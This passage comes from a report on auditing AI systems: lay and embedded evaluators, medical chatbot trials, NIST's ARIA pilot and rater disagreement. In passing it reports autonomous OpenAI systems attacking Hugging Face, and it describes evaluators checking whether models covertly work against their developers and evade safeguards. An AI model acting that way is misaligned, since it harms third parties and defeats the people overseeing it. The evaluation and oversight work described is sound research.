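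Some evidence suggests that teams do have shared gaps. *Who Audits the Auditors?* cites interviews by Holstein and colleagues in which people who build commercial AI systems described missing knowledge and biases within their own teams. Users have also noticed faults that a company had missed. After Twitter users saw bias in how the site's software cropped pictures, Twitter released the code and offered cash prizes for demonstrating harm. People who could work with code were then able to test what the users suspected.

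But people close to a system can miss a great deal. Doctors at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied knew their patients, yet corrected little of the racial bias in the care scores. Each doctor saw one patient at a time, and the bias appeared only when researchers compared thousands. In Barcelona, a woman whose profile never came up in a recruiter's search would not know the search had happened. A journalist interviewed for the field scan said that algorithms do most harm where people can least see them.

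The knowledge claim is therefore strongest for harms that people feel and can trace to the system, such as a repair that never comes. It is weakest for patterns spread thinly over many people, which take records and statistics to find. Even some harms that people feel directly look like personal bad luck until an interviewer hears the same story several times.

A direct test would be to give a team of engineers and a mixed team the same system and the same number of hours, have each team list the harms it finds, and count how many of those harms later measurements confirm. A longer list alone would prove little, because it might contain more false alarms. Showing that different assessors give different ratings would not be enough either, since they could disagree without any of them having found something new.

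### Who has a right to judge a risk?

The legitimacy claim does not depend on finding more harms. If a council makes tenants wait an extra week so that it can employ fewer clerks, the tenants bear the consequences. An engineer can estimate how many people will wait longer, but has no special authority to say that the saving justifies the delay.

Others also have a stake. A police camera may misidentify passers-by, but victims of crime may benefit if it finds a suspect. A panel made up only of people the police had wrongly stopped would leave out those victims. The claim supports hearing from each group, but not giving a veto to whichever one the auditor happens to invite.

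There are at least two reasons to give a panel a say even when voters have already elected a council. Councillors seldom see choices such as which message date a scheduler uses, and some of the people most affected cannot vote. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, for example, the risk model gave higher risk scores to non-citizens, who cannot vote in national elections. An elected council can still make the final decision, provided it hears from the people concerned and explains its choice to them.

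How much say people should have depends partly on whether they can avoid the system. Someone who dislikes a restaurant chatbot can phone instead, but council tenants usually have only one landlord, and a benefits claimant has only one benefits office. An auditor can test whether an audit meets the legitimacy claim by asking who chose the participants and whether anything they said could have changed the outcome.

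### Objections to lay assessors

Living through a harm does not teach someone how to measure it. A tenant who waited two months for a repair can explain what went wrong but not how often it happens, and a vivid story may draw attention away from a more common problem. It therefore makes sense to have tenants help choose the harms to test and judge how serious they are, while a statistician designs the sample. Some people can learn to do more of the work, as residents did in the community self-surveys of the 1940s.

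Nobody can speak for a whole group. If one tenant in ten has limited English, a randomly chosen panel of five has a 59% chance of including no such tenant (0.9⁵). The panel would need 29 people to bring that chance below 5%. Deliberately recruiting people with the relevant experiences takes fewer panelists, and each can be asked only about their own experience. A survey is much better than a panel for measuring how common an experience is.

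The organisation may also capture the panel. It could choose agreeable members, drop difficult ones, or make the role pleasant enough that members avoid causing trouble. Experts can be captured too. Hartmann and colleagues use "audit capture" for the concern that large companies could use their market power against outside auditors, and warn that hired firms may cater to their clients. It helps if someone other than the audited organisation picks the members, members serve fixed terms, and each can publish a dissent.

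Participation also takes time, often from people who have already lost a lot of it because of the system. The auditor should first read the complaints they have made. If 200 tenants have written that their reports disappear, the office can investigate that without asking eight of them to come in and repeat it.

### Participation as a show

An organisation can meet with the public for the sake of appearances. *Who Audits the Auditors?* quotes an internal audit lead at a social media company who described "feel-good moments" and sticky notes in design workshops, which led to a few small product changes at most. The audit lead said, "I've never seen any of that translate into model and into code". An audit lead at another technology company said staff there had met civil society groups, but that the company fired people who opposed its contracts with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

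These are two people's accounts, and the scan does not show how common their experience is. At the first company, nobody seems to have known how to turn what people said into engineering work. At the second, managers had a commercial reason not to listen, so better workshops would not have helped.

Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told the researchers that involving people takes more than holding a town hall and telling them to speak. It often means travelling to sit with them. This costs more than holding a meeting, but even a well-run meeting can be for show if the organisation has already signed the contract.

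An auditor can ask the organisation for one decision that changed because of what participants said. If there is none, participants may have agreed with the plan, so the auditor should also look for a record of their proposals and the reasons for rejecting any. An organisation that has neither should not describe the audit as participatory.

### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, two leading AI developers began trying to give outside evaluators an insider's access while leaving them free to report what they found. Earlier that year, OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators continuing "employee-like access", and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

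*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested a model just before its public release, but a model can do damage earlier, while the company is using it internally. Many risks also depend on the procedures and norms around the model, such as whether the company monitors every internal use. Apollo Research is in effect asking evaluators to study the AI company as a setting where its models are used.

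Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company is expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

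METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, followed in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto their publication. But Anthropic can require redactions of certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what those categories cover.

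Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR relies on donations, although AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

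Gyges concludes that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. This is a stronger objection than the one about social ties, which METR can disclose and partly manage. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, though a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe which important evidence it had to leave out, so readers know that much of the support is missing but cannot check that evidence.

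A committee of British MPs asked for the missing material. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused to supply it but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic says the information is commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason if rapid progress is the danger. But the refusal means that representatives of people who bear the risk have to trust an evaluator they did not choose. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned in September that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement.

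OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the scope of their work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research and Transluce, two of the four, published further terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively.

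| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
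| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid, with no published results on internal-only models |

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

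Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo Research without prior approval, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This might well deter employees from reporting problems. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

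These agreements barely cover the settings in which other people use AI. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. They are not designed to find problems such as chatbots giving worse answers about abortion law in North Dakota, and they would not have found that one. Accenture may come closer to covering these settings, since Anthropic values its knowledge of how businesses use AI. But a firm that advises employers may not know what happens to the applicants their software rejects.

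Evaluators who have access also need expertise. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that evaluators who test only a model may miss the effect of the software around it. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### How to put a team together

A deployer can borrow the better terms from these agreements without a billion-dollar budget. For the housing office, the auditor could proceed as follows.

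1. **Roles.** Start from the ranked list of harms and write down what the team must know to test each one. The office might need a lead auditor from outside, a statistician, a clerk, a building surveyor who can say which faults are dangerous, and eight tenants. The manager supplies records but is not on the team.

2. **Recruitment.** Look for tenants with particular experiences, such as reporting by phone, having limited English, or giving up on reporting faults. The office's contact list will probably miss the last group, so ask advice centres and doctors' surgeries as well. The lead auditor makes the final choice. The office may object to someone because of a specific conflict of interest, but must do so in writing.

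3. **Pay.** Eight tenants working 15 hours each put in 120 hours, or about three weeks of one full-time job. Pay them as advisers, whatever they find, and cover travel, childcare and interpreters. Check beforehand whether the money would reduce anyone's benefits. The clerk takes part during working hours, with a written promise that nothing said to the team will count against them.

4. **Training.** Show the tenants how the software ranks some real requests, with names removed, and practise reading a table of results. Then have the statistician and lead auditor listen to calls and visit a few homes. If the tenants cannot tell from the practice table who waited longest, the statistician should redesign the table.

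5. **Decision rights.** Settle these before testing. For example, the tenants choose at least two of the five harms to test, the surveyor decides what counts as a dangerous fault, and the statistician decides the method and sample size. The office can correct factual errors and remove personal data, but it cannot delete a finding. Any member can attach a dissent. The council decides what to do about the results and replies in writing by an agreed date.

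6. **Conflicts.** Every member declares money, shares, past and expected jobs, and close relationships connected with the office or the vendor. A tenant in a dispute with the office can still take part, because a rule against that would exclude many of the people with most to report, but should not judge their own case. Publish the declarations with the findings, along with who paid for the audit and which records the office refused to hand over.

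An office that can afford only three assessors could hire an outside auditor with statistical skills and pay one clerk and one tenant adviser to take part. The team could interview other tenants to fill some of the gaps in its experience, but the auditor should say in the report which experiences nobody on the team had.

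## Measuring harm with model tests, red teaming and field tests

The housing office's team now has a ranked list of harms and the people to investigate them. They need to measure how common each harm is and whether a change to the software reduces it. In a model test, they would send the software a fixed set of requests and score its outputs. In red teaming, they would try to make it fail. In a field test, clerks and tenants would use it for realistic tasks while the team recorded what they did and what happened next.

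Model tests cost the least to repeat. Red teaming can prove that a failure is possible and roughly indicate how much effort it takes to cause, but it can't show how often the failure happens to people who aren't trying to cause it. Field tests can estimate that frequency, but they cost more and usually involve fewer people.

### What evaluators measure now

Rismani and colleagues collected 791 published measures. Most assess the model or its output without involving users, and only 25.4% assess how people interact with that output. The researchers found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced.

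The collection contains no measures for violence that technology makes easier, such as stalking someone through an app, or for damage to culture or politics. Only 26.9% of the measures come with a stated criterion for judging the result, such as the 0.80 warning level for the disparate impact ratio. For the rest, auditors have to decide for themselves whether a result is bad. The database search covered papers published up to August 2023, so the collection probably misses most research on chatbots.

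Reuel and colleagues scored developer and third-party reports on the social impact of AI models, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for an evaluation described in enough detail to understand it properly. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Part of this gap arises because the researchers searched for outside studies that evaluated a given topic, while a developer's report scores zero on every topic it omits. The scores measure how detailed a report is, not how good the evaluation was, so a precise account of a poor test could get a 3.

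The trend within companies is harder to dismiss. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early language models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study, and Google's and Anthropic's reporting showed similar declines in detail. An employee at one developer said that companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

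Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 audits for a 2024 paper to see what they achieved, and concluded that only some of them led to accountability.

### Does the number measure the harm?

A measure is valid if it reflects the thing it is named after, and reliable if repeating the measurement gives a similar result. The housing office could define "delay" as the number of days between a tenant's latest message and the repair. Anyone with the records would compute the same figure, so the measure is reliable. But a tenant who writes every week about a leaking ceiling would never appear to have waited more than seven days, so the measure isn't valid.

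An auditor can check whether a measure is valid by asking what it leaves out, such as faults that tenants have given up reporting. The auditor can also compare it with separate evidence, for example by checking whether the tenants with the longest recorded delays also have the worst damp. A third check is to ask how staff could improve the number without helping anyone, perhaps by closing a request before the repair is finished.

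The most useful check on a pre-deployment test is whether it predicts what happens after deployment. The HONEST score, one of the measures in the collection by Rismani and colleagues, is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. It may count offensive sentences well, but finding out whether a model with a lower score upsets or excludes fewer people requires data on people.

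### A trial of medical chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) compared tests of three chatbots with what happened when people used them. Large language models (LLMs) are the kind of AI behind most chatbots. The University of Oxford (2026), where most of the researchers work, calls the trial the largest user study of LLMs for the public's medical decisions.

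Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each. The five options ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the medical conditions that could explain the symptoms.

The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant read one or two scenarios as if they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

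They also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models. The share of cases with at least one relevant condition fell sharply once people were involved:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot mentioned one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one in their final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

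The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The two groups did not differ significantly in choosing the correct course of action. About 43% of all participants chose correctly, compared with an average of 56.3% for the models alone and 20% for random guessing.

The table shows two separate losses. One, about 26 percentage points on average, occurred before the chatbot had suggested anything relevant. To see why, the researchers read 30 conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in nine of these the user never added more symptoms. Sometimes the chatbot made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to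 seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. Some of this second loss may reflect the shorter lists, since someone who names fewer conditions has fewer chances to include a correct one.

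The participants were not ill. Someone with a real headache would know more about it than a written scenario can convey and would care more about the answer, but might be too frightened or unwell to type a clear message. The trial can't show which effect is larger. It also covered mostly common conditions, for which the control group's own knowledge and search skills were probably at their best.

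### What benchmarks and simulated patients predicted

A company could have run two cheaper tests before releasing these chatbots. One is a benchmark, which Bean and colleagues built from 236 questions about the same conditions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions on which about 60% is a pass. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

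The other test replaced the participants with a second AI model that played the patient. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users did. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one.

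A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios were hardest for people. The researchers tested this by fitting lines to the results. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, people did 10 points better too. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action. They were between −0.17 and −0.01 for the conditions, so the simulation did not help show which scenarios were harder. Each line was fitted to only ten scenarios, so the researchers could have missed a modest relationship, but a developer could not safely have relied on either test.

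### Tests of newer models

The trial collected its data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Better medical knowledge alone would not close the gap, because the models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the whole scenario. A newer chatbot would have to get more information from its users and make its conclusions easier to act on.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) examined the first of these skills in three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were available in July 2026. Four scripted patients opened with a vague complaint and revealed the danger later. In 9 of 12 first replies, the models gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. One patient was vomiting and blamed food poisoning, but had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection.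 None of the models asked this patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply.

The models did much better once they had the facts. When a patient mentioned a dangerous plan, such as sleeping it off, they corrected it eight times out of nine. A short instruction to ask questions first also cut premature replies from nine to zero, although even then only one model immediately asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. The test ran each of four cases once per model and condition, so it can show that the weakness exists but not how common it is. Early advice can also be harmless if the patient keeps reading and answers the questions below it.

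OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested how urgently it told patients to seek care. According to Hua and colleagues, ChatGPT Health advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that doctors considered emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the patient's family or friends played down the symptoms.

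Question format affects such figures. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared an exam-style format with free messages written the way patients write, using 17 scenarios and several leading models, and attributed part of the measured failure to the format. A high failure rate on an exam-style test may therefore exaggerate the danger to patients, just as a high benchmark score may hide it.

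It is still unclear whether the gap between models and their users has narrowed, because these newer tests used written cases or simulated patients, and those methods failed to predict people's results in the Oxford trial. The newer tests do suggest that recent models still ask too few questions at the start of a conversation, where much of the information was lost in 2024.

*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 real sessions from 2025 on Symptomate, a public symptom checker. Visitors could choose a structured questionnaire or a chatbot, so any difference between the two may come from differences between the people who chose each. The logs include what visitors intended to do next but not what they did. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found the same limitation in research on symptom chatbots,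 which relies largely on what people say they would do. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found only four studies to review, all of older tools that follow fixed rules.

*More than Decision Support* (2026) shows how a field test can come closer to measuring outcomes. Patients shared their chatbot conversations as links or screenshots, described what a doctor later told them, and explained how the doctor's advice differed from the chatbot's. An auditor could also ask patients a few weeks later what they did and how it turned out.

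### The ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods for industry, has tried combining all three kinds of test. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application had to do at least one of three tasks: discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around someone's diet, or plan a trip.

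The tasks stand in for more serious ones. According to NIST (2025), spoilers represent private or dangerous information, dietary rules represent the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and invented landmarks represent false statements that a model makes with confidence. This lets volunteers test an application without handling anything dangerous. But a chatbot that doesn't reveal the ending of *Friends* may still reveal a medical record, so evaluators also need to check whether results on these tasks predict results on the more serious ones.

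In the model tests, an engineer sent three to eight fixed prompts per task. Red teamers tried to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to plan a drive from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers used it for a trip, meal or series they chose until they had what they needed. Experts labelled the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST converted everything to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk.

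It published results for three combinations of application and task:

| | Travel | TV spoilers | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tests, expert labels | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, expert labels | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers' views | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| **Red teaming score** | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field tests, expert labels | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field tests, testers' views | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
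| **Field test score** | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Overall score** | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The scores concern what NIST calls "validity and reliability". NIST uses "validity" to mean that an application's output meets the requirements of its intended use, which is different from the validity of a measure. NIST warns against comparing the columns because each describes a different application doing a different task.

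### How NIST combined the scores

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain the method, which they call a measurement tree. Individual labels and answers are at the bottom, and each level above summarises the one below. At the top two levels, the rules are

score for a test = mean of expert labels and testers' views

overall score = highest of the three test scores.

The model tests had no human testers, so their score comes from expert labels alone. The meal planner's field test score is the average of 3.56 and 2.03, which is 2.80. Its overall score is 6.30, the highest of its three test scores (the others are 3.39 and 2.80).

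Taking the highest score makes sense for safety because good results in other tests can't offset a bad one. But it also gives the most weight to whichever test happens to produce an extreme result, and adding another test can only raise the overall score or leave it unchanged. The meal planner's overall score of 6.30 comes from a script of just eight prompts, while the mean of its three test scores is 4.16.

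The TV application's score also depends on a less visible choice, between the median and the mean. Its five field-test questionnaire items scored 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.0. NIST used the median, 5.00, to represent field testers' views. Using the mean, 3.33, would have lowered the field test score from 4.29 to 3.46. Red teaming would then have had the worst score of the three tests, and the overall score would have been 3.55. Neither choice is wrong, but a reader who sees only "4.29" can't tell that it depends on using the median. Readers can work this out from the published tree, which is an advantage over a single index.

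The meal planner also did much worse in the model tests than in the field. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems the experts noticed, that the application may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. The first explanation can't account for most of the gap, because on the five items that experts labelled in both tests, their average was 6.30 for the model tests and 2.84 for the field tests. The script is a more likely cause. One of its prompts is a complaint that the ingredients don't include cheese, which makes little sense unless the application can see an earlier recipe.

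The travel application showed the opposite pattern. Experts found almost nothing wrong with its answers to the five scripted prompts, but on the same five items they gave it an average of 2.13 in the field and 3.04 in red teaming. A developer who ran only model tests would have underestimated the travel application's problems and overestimated the other product's.

Testers' opinions need checking as well. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. Someone planning a trip may also be unable to tell that a recommended bus doesn't exist. But users know some things better than experts do. Field testers gave the TV application the best possible score for avoiding spoilers while rating it poorly for helpfulness and completeness, possibly because it withheld too much. That would frustrate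 a viewer but might please an expert checking only for spoilers.

These figures come from 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 labelled conversations, and NIST has not yet calculated their uncertainty. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* says the programme is not designed for oversight or certification. NIST has continued the work with a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which sets out four stages for building a test around an organisation's own goals. In September 2026, NIST also published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

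### Sampling the uses of a general-purpose model

Unlike a meal planner, which has one main use, a general-purpose chatbot may help the same person with a recipe, a tax return and a suicidal friend. A team can't run a field test for every use, but it can test a deliberately chosen sample.

The team first needs a list of uses and a rough idea of how common each one is. Developers can get this from their logs. Outsiders can survey users, collect donated conversations or ask advice centres what people bring to them. Each source has gaps. For example, donors may hold back embarrassing conversations, and logs contain nothing from people who have already given up on the product.

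A purely random sample would contain too few of the conversations in which a mistake matters most. If one conversation in a thousand involves someone in crisis, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The team should therefore divide the uses into groups and deliberately test more of the rare and dangerous ones. It could get results like these, which are invented:

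| Conversations | Share of all use | Number tested | Serious failures | Failure rate | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks | 98% | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 4,900 |
| Health | 1.9% | 400 | 16 | 4% | 760 |
| Crisis | 0.1% | 200 | 30 | 15% | 150 |

The team saw 48 failures in 1,000 conversations, or 4.8%, but that is not the failure rate for the product, because the sample contains far too many crises. To correct for this, it multiplies each group's failure rate by the group's share of use and adds the results:

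overall rate = (0.98 × 0.5%) + (0.019 × 4%) + (0.001 × 15%) = 0.58%.

This overall rate is useful for tracking the product over time, but the team should also publish the separate rates, because crisis conversations account for fewer than 3% of the failures and may include most of the deaths. The rate for everyday tasks is also very uncertain. With two failures in 400 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 1.8%. Even if the team had seen no failures in 400 conversations, it could rule out only rates above roughly 0.75% (3 divided by the number of conversations).

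The sample also has to cover different users. Testers usually write clear and complete messages, unlike many of the people in the Oxford trial. The team should instead recruit people from each relevant group, describe a situation to them and let them ask in their own words. Several people should get the same situation, because differences between their conversations may decide who gets good advice. If the right answer depends on location, the team should sample locations too. Metaxa's group found the chatbots' poor answers about abortion law in North Dakota only because it had tested every state.

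Recruiting a few people and having each hold many conversations saves money but gives less information than the total suggests, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If *n* is the number of conversations, *m* the number per person and *r* the correlation between conversations by the same person, the sample is worth about

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

independent conversations. With 20 people, ten conversations each and a correlation of 0.2, the 200 conversations are worth only about 71. In the Oxford trial nobody did more than two scenarios.

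Finally, the team needs to compare the system with what people would use without it. A 4% failure rate on health questions is alarming if people would otherwise have phoned a nurse, but it may be an improvement if they would have asked a badly informed relative. Because the Oxford trial had a control group, it could show that the chatbots did not help.

### Comparing and repeating tests

A common objection is that tests tied to a setting can't be compared or repeated. Anyone can run the same benchmark on two models and rank them, but a field test in one housing office involves particular clerks, tenants and buildings, some of which will have changed by next year. A buyer choosing between two products may reasonably prefer an imperfect ranking to a detailed study of only one of them.

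The objection is partly correct. Greenberg and colleagues prove that two measurement trees can be ranked only if they have the same structure and the same rules for combining scores, and one scores no worse than the other at every point. The travel application has less than half the meal planner's overall risk score, yet field testers rated its accuracy worse, at 3.33 against 2.03. So the method would not rank one above the other even if they had done the same task. This is less convenient than a league table, but a league table would hide the fact that each application scores worse than the other on some items.

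A test can use realistic tasks and people and still follow a fixed procedure. The Oxford trial used written scenarios, random assignment and an analysis plan registered in advance. Another team could use the same scenarios and scoring to test a new model. It would also need a new control group, because an internet search in 2026 often returns an AI-written answer. It would then compare the two trials by the difference between chatbot users and controls, instead of by raw scores. The exact percentages would vary, but the team can calculate how much variation to expect from chance.

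Model tests are less repeatable than they look. Hua and colleagues used an OpenAI model that the company updates without changing its name, so the same prompts may get different answers later. Publishing a benchmark can also make its results less reliable, because its questions may end up in the next model's training data.

Slowness is a more serious problem than repeatability. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 records of medical research on language models and found that only 2.5% used a randomised, controlled or prospective design. Among the randomised trials that named a model, the median trial tested one released 21 months before publication, 62% tested a discontinued family of models, and half did not specify the version.

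They argue that researchers could avoid much of this delay by choosing current models, since the trials that did so were no further behind than other studies. The evidence is limited because there were only 22 such trials, but their suggestion to design trials so that the model can be replaced is still a good one. A hospital could keep its scenarios, consent forms and recruitment ready and run the trial again when the supplier changes the model.

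Such a trial can cost less than people assume. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, though the doctors' and researchers' time would have cost much more. A developer that compares dozens of versions a week still can't run a trial for each one. It can use model tests to reject the worst versions, give the most promising one to real users, and check whether the model tests predicted the users' results. If they didn't, the developer should change the tests before relying on them again.

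The housing office also needs comparisons, mostly with its own earlier results. It could take 200 past repair requests, half made by phone and half in writing, and have the building surveyor judge how urgent each fault was without seeing the software's ranking. The team would run these requests through every new version of the software and, for a month after each update, track how long tenants with dangerous faults actually waited. Another city could use the same procedure with its own requests. The two cities' average waiting times would not be comparable if one had older buildings or fewer repair crews, but both could check whether the software still ranked phoned requests below written ones about equally urgent faults.

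## What to do when assessors disagree about harm

Most tests of harm depend at some point on human judgement. The housing office's surveyor decides which faults are dangerous, and annotators labelled the conversations in NIST's ARIA pilot. When several people judge the same output they often disagree, and the auditor has to work out why before deciding what to report.

### How much ratings vary from person to person

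Researchers who build datasets for testing chatbots have usually asked three to five people to rate each conversation, then reduced the ratings to one label. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues instead had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. The raters varied in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers removed 19 for poor-quality work, leaving 104.

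The raters' majority label differed from the in-house safety experts' label in 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the experts saw a problem and the majority did not, while the reverse happened in only 4%. The raters may have been too lenient, but a conversation can also get a majority label of "safe" when a large minority answered "unsafe".

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to AI-generated images. The researchers recruited 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 images, so each image received about 32 ratings.

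On average, the groups differed only slightly. A woman's rating was higher than a man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.50 means no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, the largest gap between ethnic groups, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The researchers favoured images on which trained raters had already disagreed, so the gaps may be smaller for ordinary images.

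Small average differences between groups can still change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated pairs of five-person panels, one drawn from a single group and the other from everyone else. Of 450 images that might show bias, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 (5% to 6%) that the other panel passed. But each ethnic group had supplied only about six ratings per image, so the simulation kept drawing on the same few people, and some of these differences could be due to chance.

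### Measuring agreement

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,448 prompts in eight languages from Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Each prompt pairs a harmless question with a harmless picture, such as "Should I gift this?" with a photograph of a clock. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds like "attending a funeral", so a chatbot that says yes gives safe but offensive advice. Three local raters rated each answer in a sample separately for safety and cultural appropriateness.

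The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. The correction for chance matters most when harm is rare. Suppose two people rate 100 answers and each flags ten as harmful, but only two answers are flagged by both. They agree on 84 answers, but alpha is only about 0.1, because they disagree on 16 and two people who each flagged ten at random would disagree on about 18.

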